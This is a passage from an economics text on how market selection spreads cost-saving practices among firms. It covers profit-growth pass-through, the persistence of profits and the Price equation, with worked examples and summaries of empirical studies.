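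None of these types of selection creates new variety. That comes from innovation by existing firms, from new firms that do things differently, and from errors in copying, including the inexact imitation that Alchian described. Mutation is the biological analogue. In *A simple mathematical model of gradual Darwinian evolution* (2011), the mutation rate has no direct effect on how fast selection moves the average, but mutation adds variance that selection can then use.

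Innovation in firms differs from random mutation because managers are trying to improve. Andersen and Holm note that innovation therefore often moves a firm in the same direction that selection would move the industry. A successful innovation immediately raises the average, and it also adds variance if other firms do not have it yet.

But novelty can also maintain variance without producing progress. Ahmed and colleagues simulated a population of about a million, based on the influenza virus, in which a fifth of offspring had a harmful mutation and none had a helpful one. Average fitness settled at 0.8 of the maximum, with a variance of 0.035. By Fisher's principle for separate generations, selection was raising average fitness by 0.035/0.8, or about 0.044, each generation, but new mutations cancelled the whole gain. Similarly, an industry in which firms often copy good practices badly could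 have lasting differences between firms and strong selection, yet hardly improve.

*The footprint of evolutionary processes of learning and selection* (Dosi, Pereira and Virgillito, 2015) combined selection with learning and entry in a simulated industry of 150 firms over 500 periods. Market shares followed the quasi-replicator rule. When a firm's share fell to zero, a new firm replaced it, with productivity equal to the industry average adjusted by a random amount.

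The researchers compared three assumptions about learning. In the baseline, every existing firm's productivity changed by a random percentage each period. In the second, existing firms did not learn, so only entrants could bring anything new. In the third, learning was cumulative, meaning that firms with higher productivity learned more from each random opportunity.

| Learning | Entrants per period | Average age of firms (periods) | Productivity growth per period |
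|---|---|---|---|
| All firms learn independently | 12.2 | 8.5 | 4.6% |
| Only entrants bring novelty | 3.7 | 22.1 | 0.0% |
| Learning is cumulative | 17.4 | 5.3 | 3.9% |

When existing firms could not learn, the industry was calmer, its firms lasted longer, and average productivity hardly grew. In the other two versions, learning kept creating new differences, and firms kept overtaking one another. Firms in the baseline started out identical, so all the variety on which selection acted came from learning and entry. Because learning also raises productivity directly, the higher productivity growth in these two versions cannot be attributed to selection alone, and separating the two effects requires the Price equation.

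In all three versions, very fast and very slow growth were more common than in a normal distribution, even when existing firms did not learn. Dosi and colleagues attribute this to competition, which makes firms' growth rates depend on each other because one firm can gain share only if others lose it. They also report similarly fat tails in the growth rates of real industries, which is another reason to doubt that growth rates are normally distributed.

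Finally, they varied χ, the quantity in the quasi-replicator that sets how strongly the market responds to differences in productivity. When they cut it to a fifth of its usual value in the version with cumulative learning, the spread of productivity widened and many unproductive firms survived. Wide differences between firms can therefore be a sign of weak selection as well as of rapid innovation. When selection is weak, the slope of growth on productivity is shallow, so average productivity may move slowly even though the variance is large.

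## How profit turns into growth

So far the growth gap between autonomous and approving firms has been an assumption, but it can be derived from a difference in unit cost. A firm with lower unit costs can keep a higher margin to pay for new capacity, charge a lower price to attract customers, or do some of both. Pass-through, β, measures one part of this process, the extra annual growth that goes with one extra percentage point of profitability.

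### From unit cost to market share

In *Evolutionary Economics and Creative Destruction*, Metcalfe (1998) treats competition as a process in which markets turn differences between firms into economic change. A simple model of this process needs one rule for how firms invest and another for how customers respond.

Let cᵢ be firm i's cost per unit and pᵢ its price, on a scale where the industry's average price is 100. The firm's margin is pᵢ − cᵢ, and its capacity grows in proportion to that margin:

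gᵢ = f(pᵢ − cᵢ)

The number f depends on how much profit the owners reinvest and how much capital the firm needs to expand. If they reinvest 60% of profit, and each extra dollar of yearly sales requires a dollar of equipment, f is 0.6. Each percentage point of profit margin then adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. Borrowing to expand raises f, and needing more equipment per dollar of added sales lowers it.

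Customers move towards cheaper sellers at a rate δ (delta). If the whole market grows at the rate G and the share-weighted average price is p̄, demand for firm i's product grows at

gᵢ = G + δ(p̄ − pᵢ)

When δ is 3 and a firm charges one point less than average, demand for its product grows three percentage points a year faster than the market.

If demand grew more slowly than capacity, the firm would have idle machines, and if it grew faster, the firm would have a waiting list. Suppose the firm sets its price so that the two grow together. Setting the two expressions equal gives that price:

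pᵢ = (G + δp̄ + fcᵢ)/(f + δ)

Putting this price into the investment rule gives the firm's growth rate:

gᵢ = f[G + δ(p̄ − cᵢ)]/(f + δ)

The industry's average growth rate has the same form, with the average unit cost c̄ in place of cᵢ. Subtracting it leaves only the difference in cost, so the replicator equation becomes

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ × fδ/(f + δ) × (c̄ − cᵢ)

A firm gains share when its unit cost is below the share-weighted average. The fraction fδ/(f + δ) sets the speed of selection. It is always smaller than both f and δ, and is close to the smaller one when the other is much larger, so selection can go no faster than the slower of investment and customer response.

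If customers respond instantly, all firms must charge the same price, and the speed is f. Cantner and colleagues start from this one-price version. If firms can expand almost without limit on a tiny margin, they cut prices nearly to cost, and the speed is δ.

### The ten-firm industry again

Suppose f is 0.6, δ is 3 and the market grows by 3% a year. Autonomous firms have 20% of the market and a unit cost of 87, while approving firms have a unit cost of 97. The average cost is 95.

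The price formula gives 98.7 for the autonomous firms and 100.3 for the approving ones, so their margins are 11.7 and 3.3 points. Multiplying these margins by 0.6 gives growth rates of 7% and 2%, the figures used throughout for this industry. A cost advantage of 10 points therefore produces a growth gap of 5 percentage points.

The table keeps the cost advantage at 10 points and varies the other two quantities.

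| Investment response (f) | Customer response (δ) | Growth gap | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 5.0 points | 88 years |
| 0.6 | 6 | 5.5 points | 81 years |
| 1.2 | 3 | 8.6 points | 51 years |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 points | 220 years |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.4 points | 183 years |

When customers respond readily, doubling their responsiveness barely shortens the takeover time, but doubling investment cuts it by more than a third. Extra investment shortens it much less when customers are slow to switch.

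In this model, pass-through equals f, because growth is f times the margin. But multiplying a cost saving by β overstates the resulting growth when firms keep only part of the saving as margin. In the first row, autonomous firms keep 8.3 points of their 10-point cost advantage as margin and lose the other 1.7 to lower prices. Multiplying the whole saving by 0.6 would predict a growth gap of 6 points, which is slightly too high. In the fourth row, they keep only 3.3 points as margin, and the same calculation would overstate the gap threefold.

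### Where the chain breaks

More profitable firms may not grow faster if their owners take more of the profit out. At a common price of 100, the autonomous firms would have a margin of 13 points and the approving firms 3. If the approving firms' owners reinvested 60% of profit and the autonomous firms' owners only 14%, both groups would grow at about 1.8% a year. The autonomous firms would still be much more profitable, but they would gain no market share.

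Managers may also prefer not to expand. In *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010) suggest that firms have wide freedom over how much to invest, what to charge and whether to export. They think firms have this freedom because weak competition and poor information allow a firm to survive even if it passes up growth or performs only adequately.

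Finance can weaken the link between profit and growth. A profitable firm may grow slowly because it cannot borrow enough to build a large new plant, while investors may pay for another firm's expansion long before it makes a profit. Current profit limits growth mainly when outside money is scarce, so a low β could mean either that good firms are failing to expand or that they are expanding with outside money.

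Labour can be scarce too. The model can easily include Holm and colleagues' growing firms, which have to pay higher wages. Suppose each percentage point of growth raises a firm's unit cost by one point. The effective value of f then falls from 0.6 to 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38, and the growth gap in the ten-firm industry falls from 5 points to 3.3. The cost advantage in the accounts would also be only 6.7 points, because higher wages would offset the rest.

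The model assumes that a firm's unit cost does not otherwise depend on its size. But some methods work well in a small firm and badly in a large one. A rule that a manager must approve every order might cause little delay at ten orders a day and become a bottleneck at ten thousand. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* reports that productivity rises with firm revenue only up to about the 90th percentile, then falls sharply among the largest firms. The largest firms are distinguished by technology that lets them expand with less loss of efficiency.

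### When a helpful characteristic loses ground

Selection on one characteristic can also hide or reverse selection on another. Holm and colleagues adapt a method from biology that uses two kinds of information. One is the selection gradient, the effect of a characteristic on growth when the others are equal. The other is how strongly the characteristics vary together. With two characteristics, the average of the first changes at the rate

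dz̄₁/dt = b₁Var(z₁) + b₂Cov(z₁, z₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the selection gradients.

Suppose autonomous operation adds 5 percentage points to a firm's annual growth and being refused bank loans subtracts 5. Banks refuse loans to firms that make 90% of the autonomous group's output, perhaps because those firms are small, but to firms that make only 10% of the approving group's output. The refusals lower the autonomous group's growth by 4.5 points and the approving group's by 0.5, so the growth gap shrinks from 5 points to 1. If the autonomous group has 20% of the market, its share then rises by 0.16 percentage points a year instead of 0.8.

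If a refusal reduced growth by 7 points, the gap would become −0.6 and autonomous operation would lose share, even though it still helped every firm that used it. Holm and colleagues call selection confounded when a characteristic associated with growth fails to become more common. A correlation can also speed up the spread of a practice, as happened with the newer warehouses in the earlier example.

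Comparing the two groups' growth would show only the net gap of 1 point. A regression that included both characteristics could recover the 5-point effect of autonomy if enough autonomous firms had loans and enough approving firms did not. The 1-point gap is useful for forecasting the practice's share for as long as the lending pattern lasts, but a manager deciding whether to adopt the practice needs the 5-point effect.

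### Growing because a partner is strong

In Cantner and colleagues' simulations, weak suppliers gained market share by selling to strong customers, because costs add up along a value chain and competition for the final buyer depends only on the total cost.

Suppose one supplier makes a component for 40, and its customer adds 50 to finish the product. A rival supplier makes the component for 30, but its customer adds 65. The first chain costs 90 in total and the second 95. If growth responds to cost as in the first row of the table, the first chain grows 2.5 points a year faster, and its supplier gains share over the rival even though the rival's component costs 10 less. A supplier could therefore adopt a cheaper way of working and still shrink if its main customer were losing business.

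*Market Selection in Global Value Chains* (Mundt, Cantner and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea with data on 56 sectors in 43 countries from 2000 to 2014. It compared each national sector with the same sector in other countries, using value added per hour of work both in the sector itself and along its whole chain of direct and indirect suppliers. The whole chain's productivity explained growth in sales to final consumers better than the sector's own productivity did. In a separate test, the suppliers' productivity mattered at least as much as the producer's own.

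This study analyzes national sectors, such as Spanish pharmaceuticals, rather than individual firms, so it cannot show how often weak firms grow through strong partners. But it suggests one reason why studies that look only at a firm's own performance find weak selection.

### Higher margins but little extra growth

Bottazzi and colleagues looked for links between profitability and growth in data on manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees, covering 1991 to 2004 for Italy and 1989 to 2004 for France. They measured profitability as value added minus labour costs (the gross operating margin), divided by sales, and growth as the yearly change in the logarithm of inflation-adjusted sales.

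More productive firms clearly had higher margins in both countries. But when margins were plotted against growth for a single year, the points were widely scattered and a flat line fit them well. In these industries, higher profits do not seem to lead to faster growth.

They then compared each firm with itself over time, using fixed effects to remove anything about the firm that stays constant. This time they found a positive link. The median of their industry estimates was about 0.7 in Italy and 0.8 in France, so in a year when a firm's margin was one point higher, its sales typically grew 0.7 or 0.8 points faster. The estimates ranged from almost zero to nearly 1.8.

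When Bottazzi and colleagues averaged the figures over four or five years, the medians fell to 0.31 in Italy and 0.45 in France, and 12 of the 74 industry estimates were negative. Averaging normally reduces errors in the yearly figures, which by itself should have made the link look stronger. The fall suggests that short booms and slumps account for much of the yearly result.

A boom can create such a link. For example, a firm with sales of 100, materials costs of 60 and wages of 30 has a margin of 10%. If demand rises by 10% and the existing staff can handle it, materials cost 66, wages stay at 30, and the margin rises to 14 out of 110, or 12.7%. Growth is 10 points higher and the margin 2.7 points higher, which would look like a pass-through of 3.7 even though the firm has not invested any of its profit.

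Profitability accounted for only about 5% of the variance in yearly growth in most industries. Bottazzi and colleagues take this as a sign of weak selection, but the share of variance can be low even when β is not. If the standard deviation is 10 points for margins and 25 points for growth rates, and β is 0.5, profitability accounts for only 4% of the variance. A practice that raised margins by 10 points would still add 5 points to growth on average. Luck would mostly determine how fast any single firm grew, but much of it would cancel out across hundreds of firms using the practice.

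The flat line is harder to reconcile with strong selection, because selection depends on differences between firms, and fixed effects remove the lasting ones. A firm could grow faster in its more profitable years even if consistently profitable firms grew no faster than the rest. However, comparisons between firms are also distorted because firms in the same industry may serve different markets. In Bottazzi and colleagues' example, Ferrari and Fiat share an industry, but Ferrari may earn high margins in a market with little room to grow. This would hide a link between profit and growth among firms that do compete with each other.

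### New firms in the United States

Young firms might depend more on their own profits because they have less access to credit. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (*Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, 2017) followed 863 American firms founded in 2004, mostly outside manufacturing, until 2011 or closure. They measured profitability as earnings before interest and taxes divided by revenue, and compared each firm with the average for its broad sector.

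Profitability explained about 1.4% of the variance in growth. The coefficient was 0.007 on the current year's profitability and −0.011 on the previous year's. Taken literally, the first coefficient means that 10 extra points of profitability went with about 0.07 points of extra growth in the same year. The contrast with Italy and France may partly reflect extreme values, because a new firm with hardly any revenue can lose many times that revenue, and a few such firms can flatten the fitted line.

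Labour productivity explained far more, around 20% of the variance. Almost all of this came from changes in productivity, while its average level over two years explained only about 0.1%. This fits poorly with the replicator equation, in which firms grow faster because they are better than their rivals, even if they are not improving. But the link with changes is partly built into the measures, because when the same staff sell more, sales and value added per worker both rise, regardless of which caused the other.

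More productive firms were also less likely to close. About 9% of firms in the least productive fifth closed each year, compared with 4% in the most productive fifth. Profitability had no significant effect on survival once the researchers took other factors into account. A practice that raises productivity could therefore become somewhat more common through closures, even where it does little for the growth of surviving firms.

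Earlier studies of profit and growth had mixed results. Of the 13 that Dosi and colleagues list, four found a positive association, six found no clear one, and one, on South Korean firms, found a negative one. For the other two, the list gives only the share of variance explained. Alex Coad's 2007 study of French manufacturers tried to correct for the effect of growth on profit, and found that profit had at most a small effect on later growth.

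### A weakening response to productivity

Firms may respond less strongly to an efficiency advantage now than they once did. In *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe*, Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues (2025) studied firms with at least 20 employees in 19 European countries, using data that began between 1997 and 2008. They estimated how much faster the workforce grew at firms that had been more productive the year before than others of the same size in the same industry.

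For the 2000s, their coefficients ranged from 0.01 to 0.15 across countries. This means that employment at a firm with 10% higher productivity grew 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points faster per year. A comparable American estimate was 0.8 points. The response then weakened in most of the European countries. In about half of them the trend was statistically clear, and the response fell by 2% to 6% of its initial strength each year. At 4% a year, it would lose 40% of its initial strength in a decade.

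Detailed data on German manufacturers helped to explain the decline. Over time, firms raised their markups, the ratio of price to the cost of an extra unit, by more when their productivity rose. A firm that keeps a cost saving as a higher markup earns more but gives customers no new reason to switch to it. More productive firms also moved further towards methods that needed less labour. Biondi and colleagues found little sign that hiring and firing had become more costly.

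These estimates relate employment to productivity, whereas β relates growth to profitability, so they are not values of β. They may also understate the growth of firms that automate. If the autonomous firms doubled their sales without hiring anyone, their market share would rise while their employment stayed flat. Still, the movement of sales between firms also declined in these countries, so the slowdown was not confined to jobs.

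In Canada, firms with middling labour productivity grew faster than both the least and the most productive firms. Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, found this inverted U in corporate tax records, measuring growth by the increase in fixed assets such as buildings and machinery.

With a curve of this shape, wider differences between firms can reduce average growth. If middling firms expand by 6% a year and firms at both ends by 4%, moving firms from the middle to the ends lowers the average. Yang and colleagues estimated that a 1% increase in productivity dispersion was associated with a 0.06-point reduction in industry growth. This doesn't contradict Fisher's principle, which concerns variance in growth itself. But using a single value of β means assuming that each extra point of profitability has the same effect, which would be wrong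 for the firms with the highest margins if profit has a similar curve. Fixed assets are also an incomplete measure of expansion, particularly for firms that grow mainly by buying software or computing services.

### A range for pass-through

A defensible range for β is 0 to 0.5, with 0.3 as a reasonable central value. The multi-year estimates from Italy and France, 0.31 and 0.45, are the best guide to the upper half because they smooth out some of the effect of short booms. The flat line in comparisons between firms and the results for new American firms support the lower half. The yearly figures of 0.7 and 0.8 are useful for testing how much a forecast depends on β, but rising demand probably inflates them.

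If autonomous operation raised profitability by a lasting 10 points, a β of 0.3 would give a growth gap of 3 points and a takeover time of about 146 years. The takeover would take about 440 years with a β of 0.1, 88 years with 0.5 and 55 years with 0.8. These figures assume a given gain in profitability, so a forecast based on a cost saving also needs an estimate of how much of the saving firms keep as margin.

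This range measures only correlation. Fixed effects rule out some alternative explanations, such as a firm's permanent location, but they cannot show whether profit caused growth, growth raised profit, or a popular product did both. Dosi and colleagues say that they do not identify causal effects. Bottazzi and colleagues argue that their weak correlations undermine the case against taxing profits, but this goes further than their evidence allows, because such correlations could understate or overstate the causal effect. A better test would compare the growth of similar firms after an event raised profits at only some of them for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a tax refund available only in certain regions.

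## Why profit differences last

A practice can take decades to spread through growth alone, so its profit advantage has to last for decades too. Economists have been checking company accounts since the 1970s, and most find that profit gaps between firms shrink but do not close. In the simplest theory of competition, every firm would eventually earn the same return, because high profits attract imitators and new firms, which push prices down, while investors leave unprofitable firms or force them to improve.

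### Measuring how fast a gap closes

Research on the persistence of profits goes back to a 1977 article by the economist Dennis Mueller, and most later studies follow the method of Mueller's book *Profits in the Long Run* (1986). Let πₜ be the gap between a firm's profit rate in year t and the average for all firms. The method fits this equation to the firm's history:

πₜ = α + λπₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here uₜ is the year's surprise, such as a strike or an unexpected order. The slope λ (lambda) is the fraction of last year's gap that carries over into this year. If α is zero and λ is 0.5, a firm that starts 10 points above average can expect to be 5 points above after one year and 2.5 after two. The half-life of a gap is ln(0.5)/ln(λ), which is one year when λ is 0.5 and about three years when it is 0.8.

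The intercept α allows for a gap that never closes. Apart from surprises, the gap stops changing at α/(1 − λ), where it equals α plus λ times itself. If α is 2 points and λ is 0.5, the firm settles 4 points above average. A gap that starts at 10 points falls to 7, then 5.5, then 4.75, because only the part above 4 halves each year.

Permanent profit differences can therefore be large even when λ is low. λ measures how quickly the effects of good and bad years fade, but slow selection depends mainly on α/(1 − λ).

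### What the estimates show

Gschwandtner (2004), in *Profit Persistence in the "Very" Long Run*, followed 85 large American manufacturers that survived from 1950 to 1999 and 72 that disappeared during that period. The average λ was 0.34 for the survivors and about 0.2 for the firms that disappeared. Mueller's earlier figure was 0.49, and Gschwandtner thinks the fall may mean that competition in the United States increased after 1970.

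*Product regulations and persistence of profits* (Eklund and Lappi, 2018), a much larger but shorter study, covers 19,262 listed firms in 30 OECD countries. Its estimates imply a λ of about 0.24 for a country with average regulation. By contrast, *The Persistence of Corporate Profitability*, a textbook chapter for practitioners, reports that firms lose only about 10% of their excess return a year, which corresponds to a λ of 0.9.

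| Source | Firms | λ | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller | Largest US manufacturers of 1950 and 1972 | 0.49 | 1 year |
| Gschwandtner | 85 US survivors, 1950–1999 | 0.34 | 0.6 years |
| Gschwandtner | 72 US firms that disappeared, 1950–1999 | about 0.2 | 0.4 years |
| Eklund and Lappi | 19,262 listed firms, 30 countries, 1998–2013 | 0.24 | 0.5 years |
| *The Persistence of Corporate Profitability* | Average firm | 0.9 | 6.6 years |

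The last row may differ so much because it measures something else. A regression that gives all firms the same α treats a permanent gap as one that closes very slowly. If half the variance in profit rates were permanent and the other half faded with a λ of 0.3, such a regression would give a slope of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

Gschwandtner's estimates may also be too low because they exclude some firms. The method does not work when λ is 1, so Gschwandtner left out firms for which this could not be ruled out, and their gaps may be the slowest to close. But Gschwandtner reports similar results for the full group of 187 survivors.

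Estimates from other countries vary widely. Gschwandtner lists averages from close to zero up to 0.54, and Stephan and Tsapin (2008), in *Persistence and Determinants of Firm Profit in Emerging Markets*, found moderate persistence among about 3,000 Ukrainian companies. Hirsch (2018), in *Successful in the Long Run*, also found moderate persistence in a meta-analysis of 36 papers, though the results depended on the country, the period and the statistical method. Hirsch found signs of publication bias towards results that show persistence, so a simple average of published estimates would probably be too high.

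How persistence has changed over time depends on how it is measured. *Changes in persistence of performance over time* (Bennett, 2020) found that firms' profit rankings have become steadily more stable since the 1980s, while the correlation between one year's performance and the next has fallen from its peak in the mid-1980s. Both can happen if the leaders pull far ahead. A firm whose return swings between 20% and 30% has volatile profits, but it stays ahead of rivals that earn 5% to 10%.

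### How much of the spread is permanent

Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković (2020), in *Survival and the ergodicity of corporate profitability*, measured the spread of profit rates (operating income divided by total assets) among 498 American firms that survived from 1980 to 2012. These were 9.5% of the firms in their data but held 72% of the assets on average.

The distribution has the shape of a tent when plotted on a logarithmic scale. Statisticians call it a Laplace distribution, and its density is

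f(x) = e^(−|x − m|/σ)/(2σ)

where m is the median and σ the average distance from it. The median was 9.5% and the average distance 5.8 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 8.2 points. Half of all yearly results fall within 4 points of the median, but extreme ones are much more common than under a bell curve. About one result in 350 is more than 30 points above the median, while a normal distribution with the same standard deviation would put only one in about 7,600 there.

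Profits vary more among younger and shorter-lived firms, with a long tail of heavy losses that remains twenty years after entry. Eklund and Lappi's international sample has a standard deviation of 6.8 points, but only after they removed the most extreme values.

Gschwandtner's data give a rough idea of how much of such a spread is permanent. The third of survivors with the highest profits in the first three years started 47% above the norm for the economy and settled at 35% above it. The bottom third started 30% below and settled at 14% below. So 49 of the initial 77 percentage points between the two groups, or 64%, looked permanent. Averaging over three years had already removed about half the variance of the temporary part, so the permanent share in a single year's figures would be a little under half.

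Mundt and colleagues conclude instead that long-surviving firms are all equally profitable on average, and that lasting differences exist only among shorter-lived firms. They tested each survivor's 33 yearly results against the distribution across all survivors in each year. If every firm had the same long-run profitability and volatility, about 5% should fail the test by chance. Of the 498 survivors, 34 (6.8%) failed it almost every year.

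This conclusion is too strong, because the test could easily miss small differences. With a λ of 0.34, a firm's average return over 33 years has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The permanent gaps Gschwandtner found may be about that size. If the normal return is 6%, a firm 35% above it earns 8.1% and one 14% below it earns 5.2%, a difference of about 3 points. But Mundt and colleagues' results make it unlikely that differences of 10 points are common among long-lived firms.

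A standard deviation of 2 to 5 points therefore seems reasonable for lasting differences in profitability. The upper figure comes from treating half the variance in Eklund and Lappi's sample as permanent. With a pass-through of 0.3, the resulting growth rates would have a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.5 points. By Fisher's principle, selection on profitability would then raise average growth by at most about 0.02 points a year.

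In the earlier example, autonomous operation raised margin by 10 points. For a firm whose yearly sales equal its assets, that is also a 10-point gain in return on assets. Given the range above, a lasting gain of that size would be two to five times the standard deviation of lasting differences between firms. A gain that large is possible, but few firms seem to have kept one.

### Why competition does not close the gaps

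The traditional explanation is that something keeps rivals out. The European Commission's *Exploring aspects of the state of competition in the EU* (2024) found that profit rates at the most profitable of the world's largest firms have risen significantly over 25 years, and examined how entry barriers protect such firms in IT, pharmaceuticals and consumer goods.

Eklund and Lappi tested one kind of barrier, using an OECD index that rates product regulation from 0 to 6. Each extra point went with a return on assets about 0.9 points higher, but regulation had no clear effect on λ, so it seemed to raise permanent profits without changing how fast temporary ones faded. Restrictions on trade and foreign investment had the largest effect. Red tape for start-ups, the measure closest to a barrier against new firms, had no effect.

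These results depend partly on the method. When Eklund and Lappi used ordinary fixed effects, the overall index no longer had a clear effect on permanent profits, and regulation did make temporary profits fade more slowly. Only the effect of trade and investment barriers on permanent profits stayed about the same. Foreign competition may therefore matter more for profit gaps than the ease of starting a company.

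Gschwandtner also found that temporary profits lasted longer in industries where the number of establishments was growing quickly, although new competitors should have eroded them faster. Gschwandtner suggests that firms in a growing market are under less pressure to cut prices. A survivor's industry explained 26% of the variation in λ but none of the variation in permanent profits. This is weak evidence, because the 85 firms came from 61 industries, but it suggests that permanent gaps depend more on individual firms than on their industries.

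Market power is one reason profit differences last. Mueller found that companies with persistently high profits tended to have large market shares and to sell differentiated products, which customers do not see as interchangeable with a rival's. Such a firm can keep its price high without losing many sales. But a large share may result from low costs or a better product, and the pattern does not show whether the share or these advantages came first.

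Rising markups are also ambiguous. According to a UK government press release, average markups in Britain rose from just over 20% in 2008 to about 35%. The Economics Observatory's *How is competition changing across the UK economy* points out that markups can rise without weaker competition when firms must recover large upfront costs, such as software or research. A firm that spends heavily to build an autonomous purchasing system but little to run it would have a high markup on each sale even if its total return were ordinary.

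Profit gaps can also last because rivals cannot reproduce what a good firm does. Mueller's differentiated products are as consistent with this explanation as with market power. Rivals can easily see that a firm has dropped its approval rule, but they may not see the supplier records, spending limits and error checks that let it do so safely. If they drop the rule without these, they may lose money and restore it. Product regulation has little to do with this kind of protection, and a competition authority could not remove it by letting in more firms.

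Some of the gaps may exist only in the accounts. Suppose a firm earns 15 a year on recorded assets of 100, but has also built software worth 50 that its accountants treated as a running cost. Its reported return is 15% and its true return 10%, and the error may last as long as the firm keeps investing in software. By contrast, errors that affect a single year make λ look too low, because they disappear the next year. Gschwandtner removed about 40 firms with extreme figures, which deals with gross errors but not with a consistent bias like the one in the software example.

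Different measures of profit can even show different trends. In *The State of UK Competition Report April 2022*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted how many of the ten most profitable firms in each industry had also been in the top ten three years earlier. This number had risen when the CMA measured profit by markups or return on capital, but when it used earnings before interest and taxes, the number had fallen back to its pre-2008 level.

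Firms that last fifty years are likely to be unusually successful, so Gschwandtner's 72 firms that disappeared help to check for survivor bias. Profits in the most profitable third of them fell from 45% above the norm to 9% above, a much larger drop than among survivors. But profits in the least profitable third went from 37% below the norm to 41% below, so competition had not restored them before the firms left. One in eight of the 72 had permanent profits clearly above the norm. Most firms that leave do so through mergers and takeovers, and a buyer may well want a company because it is profitable.

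Luck explains only part of the spread in profits. Some firms will do well for years by chance, as Alchian's coin-tossers illustrate. But if chance were the whole explanation, only about 4 of Gschwandtner's 85 surviving firms should have had a permanent profit gap that was statistically significant at the 5% level, and 33 did. The firms that started out most profitable should also have fallen back to the norm, but they kept most of their lead.

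### Profit gaps and market shares together

A lasting profit gap does not by itself show whether selection is working, because the test is also how market shares change. Suppose the autonomous firms in the ten-firm industry keep a 10-point lead in profitability for a decade. With a pass-through of 0.3, selection would slowly raise their share from 20% to about 25%. If their share stayed at 20%, growth would not be responding to profit. In both cases, the other firms would have failed to copy whatever produced the lead, since copying it would have closed the gap.

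The limited evidence on market position points towards a weak response. The UK government reports that, over the past 20 years, the largest firms in an industry have become more likely to remain the largest. *Superstar Firms through the Generations* finds that the top American manufacturers of the 1910s, 1950s and 2010s mostly date from around 1900, although there was substantial turnover among them. Together with the flat relationship between profit and growth in Italy and France, this suggests that many firms with lasting profits do not use them to take over their markets.

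The evidence is indirect, because rankings can stay the same while shares change. A market leader could go from 30% to 45% of sales and still rank first. Stable shares can also have causes other than cautious owners. Two of the most profitable survivors in Mundt and colleagues' data, Texas Pacific Land and Great Northern Iron, were trusts whose businesses could not expand, however profitable they were.

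A firm may even earn high profits by giving up growth. In the earlier model of investment and customer response, a firm with average costs that charges 5 points more than its rivals earns 5 extra points of margin. If customers are slow to switch, with a δ of 0.3, demand for its product grows only 1.5 points a year more slowly than the market. Its owners could take out the extra profit for decades while its market share declined. Researchers who recorded only its profits would count it among the fittest firms in the industry.

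## The Price equation: separating selection from change inside firms

Under Fisher's principle, an industry's average changes only because some firms outgrow others. But firms also change while they compete. The Price equation, named after George Price, splits any change in the average into a selection effect, which comes from shifts in market share, and a within-firm effect, which comes from changes in the firms themselves.

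### Deriving the equation

Suppose a firm has market share s and characteristic z at the start of a year, and s′ and z′ at the end. The characteristic could be productivity, unit cost or the time managers spend reviewing each order. The share-weighted average changes by

Δz̄ = Σs′z′ − Σsz

where Δ means the change over the year. Writing z′ as z + Δz and regrouping gives

Δz̄ = Σ(s′ − s)z + Σs′Δz

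In the yearly replicator equation, s′ = sw, where w is relative fitness. The first sum is therefore Σs(w − 1)z. Since the new shares add up to 1, the share-weighted average of w is also 1, which makes this sum the covariance of w and z. The second sum becomes ΣswΔz, the share-weighted average of wΔz, which statisticians write as E(wΔz). The result is the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

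The covariance is the selection effect. The other term is the within-firm effect, which weights each firm's own change by its share at the end of the year. The derivation does not depend on how firms behave, so the equation holds for any fixed set of firms.

Suppose an industry has three firms, and z is output per worker.

| Firm | Market share | Productivity | Relative fitness | Selection effect | Within-firm effect |
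|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 → 0.45 | 10 → 10.5 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.225 |
| B | 0.30 → 0.30 | 12 → 12 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 → 0.25 | 15 → 16 | 1.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Industry | 1 | 11.6 → 12.325 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.475 |

Average productivity rose by 0.725. Firm A started 1.6 below the average and lost 5 percentage points of share, which raised the average by 0.05 × 1.6, or 0.08. Firm C started 3.4 above it and gained 5 percentage points, which added 0.17. Selection therefore accounts for 0.25, about a third of the rise, and improvements inside firms A and C account for the other 0.475.

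The split depends partly on a convention. The Price equation weights changes in share by the old productivities and firms' improvements by the new shares. Using the new productivities and old shares instead would give 0.275 for selection and 0.45 for change inside firms. The difference of 0.025 comes from share and productivity changing together. Holm's *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth* (2014) explains that the method most economists use, developed by Lucia Foster and colleagues, reports this part separately as a cross effect. Holm includes it in the within-firm effect.

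In the ten-firm industry, selection alone cut the average review time from 48 minutes to about 47.5. Suppose one approving firm, which had 10% of output and grew by 2% like the other approving firms, also drops its approval rule during the year. The average then falls to about 41.6 minutes. Selection accounts for 0.5 minutes of the fall, and the firm's decision accounts for the other 5.9.

The within-firm effect does not show why the firm dropped the rule. The firm's managers might have copied a rival or had the idea themselves. Andersen calls this effect the "innovation effect" but includes imitation and learning in it, and notes that it can be negative if firms fail to preserve what they know.

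### Fisher's principle as a special case

To recover Fisher's principle, let z be a firm's growth factor, 1 + g, and assume that every firm keeps growing at its own constant rate. Then Δz is zero for every firm, and the within-firm effect disappears. Relative fitness is w = z/z̄, so the selection effect is

Cov(w, z) = Var(z)/z̄

This is the yearly form of the principle.

When growth rates do not last, the within-firm effect can cancel most of a large selection effect. In the earlier example, where growth was mostly luck, the selection effect is about 4 points, but the lucky firms' return to their usual growth rates produces a within-firm effect of about −3.75 points.

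### Firms that enter and leave

This form of the equation needs two measurements of every firm. An entrant has no earlier productivity or market share, so its Δz and relative fitness are undefined. Economists therefore treat continuing, entering and closing firms separately.

Suppose instead that firm B in the three-firm industry closes. A new firm D, with a productivity of 13, takes 10% of the market. Firm A ends the year with 55% and firm C with 35%, and their productivity rises to 10.5 and 16, as before. The average rises by 1.075, from 11.6 to 12.675.

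| Effect | Firms it covers | Formula | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Continuing (A and C) | Σ(s′ − s)(z − z̄) | 0.43 |
| Within-firm | Continuing (A and C) | Σs′Δz | 0.625 |
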